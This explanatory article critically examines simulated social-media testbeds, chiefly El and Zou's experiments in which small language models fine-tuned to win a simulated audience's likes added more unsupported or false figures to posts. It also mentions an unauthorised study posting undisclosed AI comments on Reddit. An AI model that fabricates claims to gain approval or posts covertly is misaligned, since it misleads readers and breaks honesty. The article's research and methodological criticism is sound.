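# What simulated social-media testbeds can show about deployed engagement systems

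## Simulated platforms, deployed platforms and three readings of a result

A social-media testbed is a simulated platform, or part of one, that researchers build to measure how posts or automated accounts behave under an incentive they choose, such as a reward for likes. Its real counterpart is a deployed engagement system, a live platform or product that selects or generates content to increase engagement (clicks, likes, replies, shares or time spent). In some recent testbeds, language models write the posts and other language models play the readers. Training the writing models for engagement has sometimes made a larger share of their posts false or harmful. It is harder to know what would happen if a company did the same on a live platform.

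Researchers use simulations partly because live platforms are hard to access. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) reports that outsiders cannot alter the ranking or moderation software, cannot get records of what each user saw, and do not know how the platform's internal processes produce the outcomes they observe. Platform companies routinely run large experiments but seldom disclose them, and their collaborations with academics are few and selective.

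### Some terms

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. It writes by making these predictions repeatedly. *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for researchers, explains that patterns common in the training text become common in the output and rare ones stay rare. Fine-tuning is a further, smaller round of training on chosen examples that changes how the model writes.

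A persona is a short description of a person that a researcher gives a model to imitate. It is either a biography or a list of traits such as age, education and income. A language-model judge is a model whose score or choice stands in for an audience's engagement, and several judges with different personas make up a simulated audience. Because judges measure only success, researchers usually measure harm with a probe, a language model that classifies each post as, for example, disinformation or not. They report the flagged rate, which is the percentage of posts that the probe marks as harmful.

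### The path of a post

Suppose a local news page uses a language model to write its posts, and one post overstates the number of people hurt in a factory fire. Many things can happen to that post on a deployed platform.

Software checks the post against the platform's rules and may block or label it. (A check can also come earlier. El and Zou (2025) report in *Moloch's Bargain* that OpenAI's system rejected their attempt to fine-tune one of its models on election material.) If the post goes through, a ranking algorithm decides which users get it in their feeds and how high it appears. Only some of them see it, and they may like it, share it, reply with the correct number or report it. The ranking algorithm may take these reactions into account when it decides who gets the post next. Moderators may remove the post, possibly after it has had most of its views. The owner of the page then looks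 at the figures and writes a similar post if this one did well, or a more careful one if the platform penalised the account.

So the path is a loop that runs from writing through checking, ranking, viewing, reaction and possible removal, then back to the author. Studies differ mainly in how much of the loop they include.

### Four kinds of study

A judge-scored optimisation testbed reproduces the least of a deployed platform. In El and Zou's experiment, for example, a model writes competing posts about one news article, a simulated audience picks a favourite, and the researchers fine-tune the model on the favourites. This setup has an author, a simulated reader reaction, and feedback from that reaction to the author. Every judge reads every post in the comparison, so the testbed has no equivalent of ranking or view counts. It also has no moderator between the post and its readers.

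In societies of simulated users, the users also interact. *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviews 35 such studies, all with several agents whose behaviour depends on the other agents or on the state of the system. A typical agent has a persona, a memory module that stores and retrieves what has happened to it, and sometimes a planning module. One of the studies compared simulated users' decisions to share, post or stay inactive on social media with those of actual users. Posts can spread through a network in this kind of study, but not in one that uses a fixed panel of judges. The simulation ranks or removes posts only if someone has programmed rules for doing so.

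On a mock platform, human participants use an imitation of a social-media platform. In *Can Platform Design Encourage Curiosity?* (2026), for example, participants download an app called *Spark Social*, set up a profile and spend a fixed time, such as 15 minutes, reading, posting and commenting. They believe that the other accounts belong to people, but a language model runs all of them. *VIRENA* (2026) describes a more configurable system with copies of Facebook, Instagram, Reddit, X and two messaging services, where several participants and language-model agents interact live. Researchers can choose how its moderation software detects a post (by keywords, patterns or an AI prompt) and whether it flags the post, deletes it or shows a warning. *Outer Limits* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) points out that participants' actions on mock platforms are invisible to their actual networks, so a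 like or a share has no effect on anyone's reputation.

A field experiment randomises what happens to people on a real platform. Mao and colleagues mention a study by Meta that altered the news feeds of nearly 700,000 users, and a Facebook experiment on voter turnout with 61 million participants. Both needed the company's cooperation. More recently, independent researchers have used browser extensions to reorder the posts in volunteers' own feeds, which lets them control exposure to posts but not the wording. Outsiders can also build feeds and moderation services for open platforms such as Bluesky. A field experiment includes the whole loop, though the researchers usually change one step and measure a few others. Live experiments can also affect people who never agreed to take part. For example, the moderators of one Reddit community reported an unauthorised study that had posted undisclosed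 AI-written comments there.

The table gives the typical case for each kind of platform, but the boundaries between them are not sharp. *Outer Limits*, for example, is a hybrid. It is a browser extension that replaces posts and comments on a real Reddit page and intercepts the participant's votes and replies before they reach the site. Its 219 test participants did not rate altered posts as significantly more unusual than authentic ones.

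| Step | Judge-scored testbed | Society of simulated users | Mock platform with people | Field experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written | By the model under study | By simulated users | By researchers, bots and participants | Mostly by real users |
| Checked | No | If programmed | Optional | Yes |
| Ranked | No | If programmed | As the researchers set it | Yes, sometimes altered |
| Seen | By every judge | By simulated users | By people, usually briefly | By people in daily use |
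| Reacted to | Judge's choice | Simulated | Real, without social stakes | Real |
| Removed | No | If programmed | Optional | Yes |
| Feedback to author | Fine-tuning | Simulated replies and likes | Within the session | Real and continuing |

### From a flagged rate to an amount of harm

The steps of the loop can be put into one line of arithmetic:

**harm = posts × harmful share × views per harmful post × share of those views that moderation does not prevent × harm per view**

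"Views per harmful post" means the views that an average harmful post would get if nobody intervened, and "harm per view" is an average over the views that actually occur. These definitions make the line true for any harm that comes from people seeing posts. It leaves out harm by other routes, such as a general loss of trust among people who never saw the posts.

Some invented numbers show how the factors interact. Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 posts a day, of which 2% are harmful. Each harmful post would draw 100 views without moderation, and moderation prevents half of those views. People then see harmful posts 1,000,000 times a day. If the harmful share rises to 6% and nothing else changes, the figure rises to 3,000,000. If moderators respond to the increase so that only one view in six gets through, the figure returns to 1,000,000. If moderation instead stays the same but the ranking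 algorithm favours harmful posts, so that each would draw 300 views without moderation, the figure rises to 9,000,000.

Most testbeds measure only the harmful share, using the flagged rate. A judge's preference for a post may carry some information about how many views it would get, but these testbeds have no ranking algorithm to turn preference into views. Harm per view is even harder to infer, because it depends on whether readers believe the post and what they do about it. For example, a slightly wrong casualty figure and a dangerously wrong drug dose may each count as one flagged post.

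### Internal and external validity

Social scientists' standard terms for this kind of gap are internal and external validity. A study has internal validity if it correctly identifies cause and effect in its own setting. For a testbed, that means the rise in the flagged rate came from the training and not from chance or a quirk of the probe. Testbeds are well suited to showing this because researchers can run the same model before and after training and repeat the comparison at will. *Bringing External Validity into Sociological Research* (Breen and Pan, 2026) defines external validity as whether the same cause still has the same effect outside the situation studied.

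Egami and Hartman (2022), in *Elements of External Validity*, make this precise. Let Y be the outcome, T the treatment (1 if someone receives it, 0 if not) and c the context. The effect in the study is the average of

Y(T = 1, c) − Y(T = 0, c)

over the study's population P. The effect that people care about is the same difference with up to four substitutions: a target population P′, a target treatment T′, a target outcome Y′ and a target context c′. External validity always concerns a stated target, and Egami and Hartman stress that no experiment is valid for every target. A testbed result might carry over to a small forum without moderators and fail to carry over to Facebook.

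Each substitution can make a testbed result misleading about a deployed platform. Models with personas stand in for human users. Posts that a model has learned to write for a judge may differ from those a company would get by training on clicks. A judge's choice of one post over another is different from a user sharing it, and a flagged post has not necessarily harmed anyone. The testbed also compares posts without a platform's ranking, moderation and competitors. Egami and Hartman consider differences in treatment and outcome much harder to correct after an experiment, so they advise researchers to design both as close to the target as possible.

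The setting often does not vary within a study. If no run of a testbed includes moderation, researchers cannot learn from its data what moderation would change, however many runs there are. They then have to assume that they have measured every feature through which the setting alters the effect, and randomisation cannot make that assumption true. Running the same testbed with and without moderation would supply some data, but only about simulated moderation.

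Larooij and Törnberg judge simulations by their operational validity, meaning whether the output is accurate enough for the intended use. A simulation accurate enough to show that a harm can occur may still be useless for estimating its size.

### What a result could be claiming

If training for engagement raised a testbed's flagged rate from 2% to 6%, readers could draw quite different conclusions about live platforms from that finding.

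On the most modest reading, a testbed result is an existence proof. It shows that harm of this kind can arise with this model, this audience and this training, but not how often such conditions occur outside the testbed. Mook (1983), in *In Defense of External Invalidity*, defended laboratory psychology on these grounds, arguing that artificial findings can be interesting because they "show what can occur, even if it rarely does". In Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation, for example, simple rules about neighbours were enough to produce segregated communities. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, note that the model did this without replicating any particular community. The model could not be used to explain why a given city was segregated because, as Larooij and Törnberg remark of such models in general, several mechanisms can produce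 the same pattern.

Someone who reads the result as an upper bound claims that deployed harm will be no larger than harm in the testbed, on the assumption that the moderators, sceptical readers and penalties on live platforms can only reduce it. But a testbed measures a percentage of posts rather than an amount of harm, so the claim needs a common unit. The obvious choice is the relative increase. The flagged rate tripled in the testbed, so on this reading the same incentive would at most triple the harm on a live platform. That would follow if the harmful share rose proportionally no more on the platform than in the testbed, and if the product of the other factors in the formula did not grow.

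A forecast is a stronger claim, because it treats the testbed's figure as an estimate of the size of the deployed harm, which in this example would roughly triple. For the forecast to be right, the other factors must stay about the same, or someone must measure how they change and include those changes in the calculation.

If evidence from live platforms showed far less harm than the testbed figure, the forecast would be wrong but the upper bound would still hold. If it showed far more, both would be wrong. Neither finding would refute the existence proof, because it is not a claim about the amount of harm.

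A weaker claim about deployed systems is that only the direction or ordering of effects carries over. The claim might be that training for engagement also raises harm on live platforms, by an unknown amount, or that one training method does more damage than another in both settings. Egami and Hartman call generalising the direction of an effect sign-generalisation, and show that it needs much weaker assumptions than generalising the effect's size. Wu and colleagues reach a similar restriction because simulated people tend to act like an "average persona". When GPT-4 played a number-choosing game, its most frequent choices matched the most frequent human ones, but it picked the less popular numbers much more rarely than people did. Of the 21 simulation studies that Wu and colleagues reviewed, fewer than half explicitly assessed this kind of variety, and most of those that did found less of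 it than in human populations. Where variety is lacking, they recommend that researchers limit their claims to qualitative, group-level patterns.

Even the direction of an effect can change between the laboratory and the field. Mitchell (2012), in *Revisiting Truth or Triviality*, compared laboratory and field results in 217 cases from 82 meta-analyses. The results agreed most closely in industrial and organisational psychology, and large laboratory effects carried over more reliably than medium and small ones. Effects from social psychology, the field closest to what social-media testbeds study, most often changed sign outside the laboratory. Those experiments used human subjects, so the risk may be greater in testbeds that simulate their users.

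## A worked case: training language models on a simulated audience

El and Zou ran their judge-scored testbed on three tasks. A language model wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for political candidates, or social-media posts about news articles, and simulated customers, voters or readers chose between them. Their paper, *Moloch's Bargain*, came out in October 2025 and then at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. The title is their name for competitive success that sacrifices honest and harmless behaviour. The social-media task is the closest of the three to a deployed engagement system, and it produced the largest increase in harm but also some clear decreases.

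### From an article to a winning post

The social-media task uses 1,024 news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. For each article, the model under study writes two posts, with instructions to aim for the most likes "while staying faithful to the facts". El and Zou tested two models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, both small enough to fine-tune on a single graphics processor in an hour or two.

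OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini simulates the audience. For each of 20 personas, it receives the persona and the two posts, with an instruction to imagine scrolling through a feed and pick the post that this character would like. It writes out its thoughts before choosing. The post with the majority of the 20 votes wins.

The personas are film characters from Occhipinti, Tekiroğlu and Guerini's *PRODIGy* (2023), a dataset of dialogues and character profiles drawn from film scripts, which avoids the privacy problems of using real people's data. They include Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and the bitter, typecast actor from *Galaxy Quest*. *Training For Engagement Can Degrade Alignment*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI, calls the small panel of simulated people a significant limitation. A larger panel would help only partly, because the same model simulates every member and its biases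 may affect all of them.

Two details of the prompt affect what the audience can reward. The personas have to like one of the two posts, whereas a person scrolling through a feed can ignore both. The prompt also leaves out the news article, so a persona can judge whether a casualty figure sounds plausible but cannot check it against the source. An invented number that makes a post more vivid may therefore win votes and is unlikely to lose any.

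### Two ways to train on the audience's choices

For an article x, y¹ and y² are the two posts about it, and y⁺ is the winner. A model with parameters θ that receives x writes the post y with probability π_θ(y | x), which is the product of the probabilities of the post's tokens, each given x and the tokens before it.

The simpler method, rejection fine-tuning, throws away the losing post and makes the winner more probable. Training adjusts θ to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

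**L_RFT(θ) = − average over articles of log π_θ(y⁺ | x)**

Text feedback adds a second exercise. The model also learns to predict the thoughts that each persona wrote while comparing the posts. If r_j stands for the thoughts of persona j, the loss is

**L_TFB(θ) = L_RFT(θ) − λ × average over articles of Σ_j log π_θ(r_j | x, y¹, y²)**

where the sum runs over the personas and λ sets how much the second exercise counts. A vote tells the model only which post won, while a comment that one post was too vague also gives a reason.

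Neither loss has a term for truth or safety, so a fabricated claim affects training only by raising or lowering a post's chance of winning. El and Zou apply their harm probes after training.

Rejection fine-tuning can also copy only as much invention as the winning posts contain. Before training, the disinformation probe flagged 1.66% of Qwen's posts. Each article had two posts and one winner, so even if every flagged post won, at most about 3.3% of the winners would have been flagged, assuming Qwen invented as often in the training posts. After rejection fine-tuning, the probe flagged about 4.0% of posts. Qwen may have picked up a more general habit, such as putting more figures into its posts, but this is a guess because the gap between 3.3% and 4.0% is only about seven posts in 1,024.

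### Results for social media

El and Zou then had each trained model compete against its untrained version in front of the simulated audience. They report the excess win rate, the number of percentage points by which the trained model's share of wins exceeds 50%. Qwen trained with text feedback won 57.5% of its comparisons, an excess win rate of 7.5 points. They used gpt-4o, a larger OpenAI model, to check for two harms, disinformation and encouragement of unsafe behaviour.

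They also repeated the whole experiment with a second audience, in which each persona was a demographic profile with randomly chosen traits instead of a biography. The table gives the results for both audiences. "Rejection" means rejection fine-tuning and "feedback" means text feedback.

| Audience | Model and training | Excess win rate | Disinformation, before → after | Relative change | Unsafe encouragement, before → after | Relative change |
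|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Qwen, rejection | +5.44 | 1.66% → 3.97% | +139.2% | 1.60% → 1.69% | +5.6% |
| Biographies | Qwen, feedback | +7.51 | 1.66% → 4.79% | +188.6% | 1.60% → 1.86% | +16.3% |
| Biographies | Llama, rejection | +2.82 | 7.78% → 6.64% | −14.7% | 0.98% → 1.24% | +26.5% |
| Biographies | Llama, feedback | +2.43 | 7.78% → 5.53% | −28.9% | 0.98% → 1.37% | +39.8% |
| Demographic profiles | Qwen, rejection | +2.37 | 2.70% → 2.38% | −11.9% | 1.73% → 1.50% | −13.3% |
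| Demographic profiles | Qwen, feedback | +5.70 | 2.70% → 4.79% | +77.4% | 1.73% → 1.66% | −4.0% |
| Demographic profiles | Llama, rejection | +5.10 | 5.86% → 4.39% | −25.1% | 1.30% → 1.20% | −7.7% |
| Demographic profiles | Llama, feedback | +5.83 | 5.86% → 5.66% | −3.4% | 1.30% → 1.33% | +2.3% |

The best-known figure, the 188.6% increase in disinformation, corresponds to a change from about 17 flagged posts in 1,024 to about 49. If the posts are independent, the standard error of this 32-post difference is about 8 posts, so the increase is too large to attribute to chance in which posts the model wrote. The 16.3% increase in unsafe encouragement amounts to about three posts, with a standard error of about six, so it could be due to chance.

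Engagement rose in all eight combinations of model, training and audience, but disinformation rose in only three, all with Qwen. With text feedback and demographic personas, Llama had the second-largest gain in engagement, 5.83 points, while its disinformation fell slightly. So in this testbed, models usually learned to please the audience without inventing more numbers.

Llama also started with a much higher flagged rate, 7.78% before training, compared with 4.79% for Qwen even after training had nearly tripled its rate. Choosing between these two models would have changed a company's disinformation rate more than training either one for likes.

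Low starting levels also distort averages of relative changes. For the audience with biographies, El and Zou average the four relative changes in disinformation and get an increase of 71.1%. Averaging the flagged rates instead gives a rise from 4.7% to 5.2%, an increase of 11%. For the demographic audience, the average relative change is +9.2%, but the average flagged rate barely changes, from 4.28% to 4.31%.

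El and Zou acknowledge that results vary more for the demographic audience. Populist language in campaign statements and misrepresentation in sales pitches still rose, by 19.3% and 18.0% on average. Disinformation in campaign statements did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement on social media fell by 5.7%. El and Zou suggest that populism and exaggerated marketing appeal to most kinds of people, while disinformation may work by playing on a reader's worldview and life experience, which a demographic profile leaves out. This is plausible, but it does not explain why Llama's disinformation also fell for readers who had biographies.

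An appendix figure plots engagement gains against harm, but it cannot be used to determine how often the two occur together because it includes only the combinations in which both training methods raised engagement and harm.

### The pairs of figures in the abstract

The abstract pairs each gain in success with an increase in harm. For social media, the gain and both increases in harm come from the same model and training method, Qwen with text feedback. But for sales and elections, the abstract pairs results from different training methods or different models. The ICML version has the same pairs.

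| Pair in the abstract | Source of the success figure | Source of the harm figure | Change in harm where the success occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3% more sales, 14.0% more deceptive marketing | Llama, rejection | Llama, feedback | +5.7% |
| 4.9% more votes, 22.3% more disinformation | Llama, feedback | Qwen, rejection | +26.2% |
| 4.9% more votes, 12.5% more populist rhetoric | Llama, feedback | Qwen, rejection | +8.5% |
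| 7.5% more engagement, 188.6% more disinformation | Qwen, feedback | Qwen, feedback | +188.6% |

Because of these mismatches, the pairs can't show how much harm accompanies a given gain in success. Not all of the mismatches exaggerate the harm, since the first disinformation figure for elections is lower than the matching one. The units also differ. The "6.3% increase in sales" is an excess win rate of 6.3 points among simulated customers, whereas the 14.0% is a relative change in the flagged rate, from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three pitches in 1,024. The flagged rate was 2.54% in two of the three measurements before training and in two of the three after.

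In the sales task, rejection fine-tuning left Qwen practically level with its untrained version (an excess win rate of 0.08), yet its misrepresentation rate rose by 57.1%, or about five pitches. Greater success with customers can hardly explain that increase. It could be noise, or a side effect of fine-tuning a model on its own pitches, whichever ones win. Researchers could test this by training another copy on pitches picked at random and comparing it with the copy trained on winners. El and Zou's experiments cover two models, three tasks, two training methods and two audiences but include no such control, so the testbed cannot fully separate the effect of competing for an audience from the effect of further training.

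### What the disinformation probe detects

The disinformation probe tests whether a post introduces numbers, statistics or other quantitative claims that the prompt, which includes the article, does not explicitly contain. This is narrower than the usual meaning of "disinformation", which is falsehoods that someone spreads on purpose.

El and Zou give the example of posts about a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan. According to the source article, at least 78 people died. The untrained model gave no death toll. After rejection fine-tuning, the model gave the correct one, and after training with text feedback, it wrote that the bomb had killed 80. El and Zou note that small distortions can be harmful in crisis reporting.

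The test can also flag a true statement. Another article mentions that the French Open has been at Roland Garros since 1928, and a post that correctly gave the number of years since then would be flagged because that figure is not in the article. But a post that blamed the wrong group for the bombing would pass if it got the numbers right. The rise from 1.66% to 4.79% is therefore best described as a rise in unsupported numbers, which may be a sign of other kinds of falsehood that the probe does not measure.

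### Repeated runs and hand-labelled examples

El and Zou report each flagged rate as the average of three runs, with a standard deviation. The standard deviations are usually small, which makes the results look very certain. For social-media disinformation with biographical personas, they divide each change by its standard deviation and get an average of 22.6. Almost all of that average comes from Qwen with text feedback, where the increase was 188.6% and the standard deviation only 2.1%.

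But the runs probably do not repeat the training. There are 24 combinations of model, task, method and audience, and one training run takes one to two hours on a graphics processor. Training each combination once would take 24 to 48 hours, and training each three times would take 72 to 144 hours, but the whole project used only about 75 hours, including the time to write the posts and hold the competitions.

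The three runs most likely repeat the probe's scoring of the same posts, or at most the writing of new posts about the same articles. Untrained Llama's disinformation rates were 7.71%, 8.01% and 7.62%, a standard deviation of 0.2 points, while independent samples of 1,024 posts would typically vary by about 0.8 points. The probe also flagged unsafe encouragement in 0.98% of the model's posts, or ten in 1,024, all three times. If the runs repeat only these steps, the standard deviation leaves out how much the result would change with another round of training or another set of articles.

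The untrained models suggest how large that missing variation might be. Their instructions do not mention the audience, so their flagged rates should be about the same in both versions of the experiment. Yet Qwen's disinformation rate was 1.66% in one and 2.70% in the other, and Llama's was 7.78% and 5.86%. This difference greatly affects the headline figure. Qwen trained with text feedback ended at 4.79% with both audiences, which is an increase of 188.6% from the first starting rate but 77.4% from the second.

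The probes make mistakes. To check them, El and Zou labelled 20 examples by hand for each probe, ten positive and ten negative. The disinformation probe for social media was right on nine of each. The unsafe-encouragement probe was right on all ten negatives but only six of the ten positives.

Samples this small cannot establish the error rate of a probe for rare harms. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the relation between what a judge reports and what is true. Applied to a probe, it is

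**p = h × q₁ + (1 − h) × (1 − q₀)**

Here p is the expected flagged rate and h is the true share of harmful posts. The sensitivity q₁ is the chance that the probe flags a harmful post, and the specificity q₀ is the chance that it passes a harmless one. When h is small, nearly all posts are harmless, so even a low rate of false alarms can produce most of the flags. Solving for h gives a correction that statisticians have used for medical tests since 1978:

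**h = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)**

If the hand labels are accurate, q₀ and q₁ are both 0.9 for the disinformation probe. The corrected rate for Qwen is then −10.4% before training and −6.5% after it, which is impossible because a rate can't be negative. The probe flagged only 1.66% of untrained Qwen's posts, so its actual false-alarm rate on them cannot be much above 1.7%. Ten harmless posts are too few to measure a rate that low. Even if the probe made no mistakes on those ten, its false-alarm rate could be as high as about 26%. Ruling out a rate above 1% would take about 300 harmless posts without a mistake.

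It is also unclear whether the probe's errors are missed harmful posts or false alarms. In their table, El and Zou count the four wrong answers on unsafe encouragement as harmful posts that the probe missed. That is right if a human judged the ten positives to be harmful. But if only about 1% of posts are harmful, finding ten would mean reading around a thousand. It would have been much easier to take ten posts that the probe had flagged, in which case the four errors are false alarms. If the disinformation posts were also chosen by the probe's labels, one in ten of the posts it passed contained an unsupported number, and Qwen's true disinformation rate would be about 11% before training and 14% after.

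The measured increase for Qwen is more reliable than the measured levels. If the probe has the same error rates before and after training, the correction divides the increase by q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for a useless one. The true increase would then be somewhat larger than the measured one. But the error rates may not stay the same. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes a judge that marked two models' answers to biology exam questions. Its value of q₀ + q₁ − 1 was 0.38 for one model and 0.09 for the other, and applying one correction to both gave a confident estimate in the wrong direction.

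Something similar could happen with a model before and after training. If trained posts contain more figures, the probe has more chances to flag a supported number as invented. If it catches 90% of the real cases, a rise in its false-alarm rate from 1% to about 4.2% would produce Qwen's entire increase, with no change in the true rate. There is no evidence that this happened, but the hand-labelled sample could not have detected it. In one example with a fairly inaccurate judge, Lee and colleagues needed about 200 human labels to get a confidence interval narrower than ten percentage points. Detecting the three-point change here would probably take many more, drawn separately from posts before and after training.

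### The test with human shoppers

The trained models may also have learned to write text that appeals only to gpt-4o-mini. El and Zou raise this possibility, noting that a simulated audience may favour text that resembles its own style. One of their side experiments is consistent with this. When they trained gpt-4o-mini as the writer and also used it as the audience, text feedback lowered its success on social media by one point with biographical personas. The audience's comments may have helped Qwen partly by passing on gpt-4o-mini's style, which gpt-4o-mini already had. El and Zou think that feedback may also transfer useful knowledge, and consider the evidence inconclusive.

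They tested the worry more directly with people. Forty participants from Prolific, a service that recruits people for online studies, compared pairs of product descriptions, one from a model before training and one after. Half the participants answered 25 questions and the other half 24. Excluding two people who failed attention checks left 925 choices, and 520 of them (56.2%) favoured the trained model. That is an excess win rate of 6.2 points, compared with 5.93 in the simulation. El and Zou call this strong transfer from simulation to reality.

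It is good evidence that the gain was not just a quirk of the simulated customers. But the near-perfect match is partly luck. Even if all 925 choices were independent, the 95% confidence interval for people would run from about 3 to 9.4 points. The choices were not independent, because 38 people each answered about two dozen questions and at most 19 people judged each pair. If one description in a pair is better written, most of them will choose it. The result would still be statistically significant at the 5% level if choices about the same pair had a correlation of 0.1, but not if the correlation were 0.2.

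The test also covered only sales, so no people compared the social-media posts, where the large increase in disinformation occurred. Participants said which description would make them more likely to buy, but were not asked whether it was accurate. At a misrepresentation rate of 2.6%, only one or two of the 49 trained descriptions would have been misleading by the probe's standard. The test therefore shows that people liked the trained model's writing somewhat better, but not whether they would reward or punish a false claim.

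El and Zou also respond to doubts about simulated audiences by arguing that some real audiences may soon be language models. If a shopper's AI assistant reads product descriptions and decides what to buy, a model trained on simulated customers is training on something close to its actual market. This is a fair point for online shopping, but it applies less well to social media unless software takes over much of the reading there too.

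El and Zou list training on real people's feedback as future work. They expect it might reduce the harm, because real users "can draw on external knowledge and penalize fabricated information". Their simulated readers had little chance to do this, since they never saw the article and lost nothing by liking a post with a false number.

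## Do language-model judges predict what people click and share?

El and Zou's models learned from gpt-4o-mini's choices, so their results apply to live platforms only to the extent that those choices resemble what people do in a feed. The model may answer a question differently from people, and people's answers may differ from what they do while scrolling. El and Zou's test with human shoppers compared the model's answers with people's answers, but the participants made no purchases.

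### A considered choice and a quick click

A language-model judge processes every word of a post and always gives an answer, whereas people in a feed skim and usually do nothing. When Upworthy, a US publisher, tested headlines on its website, visitors clicked on about 1.5% of the article previews, according to *The Upworthy Research Archive* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2021). Some of these previews sat at the bottom of the page, where not every visitor saw them.

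A simulation can try to account for how rarely people act. One prompt in *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026) includes a reminder to simulated users that "humans typically take a very limited number of actions on average". El and Zou's personas, however, had to pick a post every time, and a forced choice can reverse the result. Suppose that 2% of readers love one post and would click on it, while the other 98% slightly prefer a rival post but would click on neither. The rival would win 98% of the votes if every reader had to choose, but on a platform only the first post would get clicks.

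Engagement also depends on things outside the text. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) notes that earlier studies of online popularity used signals such as the author's authority, the timing and the network through which a post spreads. A judge given only the text can't account for these, so the fairest test keeps them constant and varies the wording. Upworthy ran thousands of tests like this.

### The Upworthy headline tests

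For each article, Upworthy's staff wrote several headlines, sometimes with different images, and the website picked one version at random for each visitor. Editors watched the clicks and stopped the test when they thought they had enough information. Matias and colleagues published an archive of all 32,487 tests the company ran between January 2013 and April 2015, with 538 million views and 8.2 million clicks. Several groups have since used it to evaluate language-model judges.

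Matias, Munger and colleagues (2024) reported in *Author Correction* that randomisation in the archive had probably failed between 25 June 2013 and 10 January 2014. Upworthy's software chose versions at random, but a web cache, which stores copies of pages to cope with heavy traffic, probably served only one version at a time. The fault may have affected 7,004 tests, or 22% of the archive. Matias and colleagues advise researchers to exclude the whole period from causal studies.

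Many of the recorded winners are also uncertain. The average version got about 54 clicks, and chance alone would typically move that number by about seven. When two headlines get similar numbers of clicks, the one with more may not be the better one, so even a perfect judge would sometimes appear wrong.

### Ten personas against one generic reader

Maiorano (2026) used the archive to test whether personas help a judge predict clicks (*Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?*). From 1,695 tests with at least 3,000 views per headline, Maiorano selected the 190 in which one headline beat every other by a statistically significant margin. This selection makes the task easier than usual because the winners are fairly clear.

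Two models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, rated each headline from 0 to 1 for how likely the reader would be to click on it. In one condition, the model answered as each of ten personas, such as a 38-year-old working mother who checks Facebook in the evening. In the other, it answered as "a typical U.S. social-media news reader in 2014". Each headline got 30 ratings per condition, three from each persona or all from the generic reader. The average rating determined the headline's rank.

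The generic reader picked the winning headline more often than the panel did. With Gemini, the generic reader was right in 54.8% of tests, compared with 39.1% for the panel. With GPT-4.1, the figures were 61.7% and 42.0%. (If a judge tied two headlines for first place and one of them was the winner, it got half a point.) Maiorano also had Gemini results on 399 tests chosen by looser criteria, where random guessing would succeed 30.4% of the time. On these, the panel succeeded 34.6% of the time, which is not clearly better than guessing, and the generic reader succeeded 49.2% of the time.

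The top choice says nothing about the rest of the ranking, so Maiorano also calculated Kendall's correlation, which compares two rankings one pair at a time. Suppose that headlines A, B and C had click rates of 2.0%, 1.5% and 1.0%, and a judge ranked them A, C, B. The judge correctly puts A above B and A above C, but has B and C the wrong way round. With two pairs right and one wrong, the correlation is

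**(2 − 1) / 3 ≈ 0.33**

A perfect ranking scores 1, a completely reversed one scores −1, and random rankings average 0. Maiorano used a version that adjusts for ties:

**τ_b = (S − R) / √((S + R + T₁)(S + R + T₂))**

Here S is the number of pairs ordered the same way in both rankings, and R is the number ordered in opposite ways. T₁ is the number of pairs tied only in the judge's ranking, and T₂ is the number tied only in the click rates. If the judge had ranked A first and rated B and C equally, S would be 2, R would be 0 and T₁ would be 1, which gives 2 / √(3 × 2) ≈ 0.82.

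The panel's average correlation was about 0.08 with both models, and the generic reader's was about 0.34. If there are no ties, a correlation of 0.08 means that the judge orders about 54% of pairs correctly, and 0.34 means about 67%.

| Model | Measure | Panel | Generic reader | Gap (95% interval) | Gap without the fault period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Winner picked | 39.1% | 54.8% | 15.7 points (7.1 to 24.0) | 11.4 points (1.7 to 21.0) |
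| Gemini | Kendall's correlation | 0.082 | 0.336 | 0.222 (0.061 to 0.385) | 0.157 (−0.030 to 0.346) |
| GPT-4.1 | Winner picked | 42.0% | 61.7% | 19.7 points (10.6 to 28.7) | 22.4 points (12.2 to 32.7) |
| GPT-4.1 | Kendall's correlation | 0.088 | 0.345 | 0.257 (0.119 to 0.391) | 0.272 (0.118 to 0.425) |

Maiorano added the check in the last column after the main analysis because 42 of the 190 tests date from the months of the randomisation fault. Without those tests, the generic reader still picked the winner more often with both models, but Gemini's advantage in Kendall's correlation could be due to chance.

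In 51 tests, Gemini's generic reader gave all the headlines the same average rating, so there was no ranking to correlate with the clicks. The gap in Kendall's correlation for Gemini therefore covers only the 136 tests in which both conditions produced a ranking, which is why it is smaller than the difference between the two averages.

The experiment does not show why the panel did worse. My-side explanations aside, the wording of the personas is an obvious suspect.

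Five of the ten descriptions include a dislike of clickbait, hype, tricks, sensational headlines or repetitive viral formats, and Upworthy was known for roughly that kind of headline. People who say they dislike clickbait may click on it anyway, but a model may treat the description as an instruction and rate such headlines lower every time. This is only a guess, since Maiorano did not test other descriptions.

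The panel did better than the generic reader on data from Reddit. Maiorano found images that people had posted to the same community under different titles, and had Gemini predict which title got the highest share of upvotes. The panel was right in 40.3% of about 600 cases and the generic reader in 30.2%. Upvotes are more like the likes in El and Zou's testbed than clicks are. But nobody randomised the titles, and the posts went up at different times and reached different people. Neither condition's full ranking of the titles was clearly related to the votes, with correlations of −0.01 and −0.03 on a measure similar to Kendall's.

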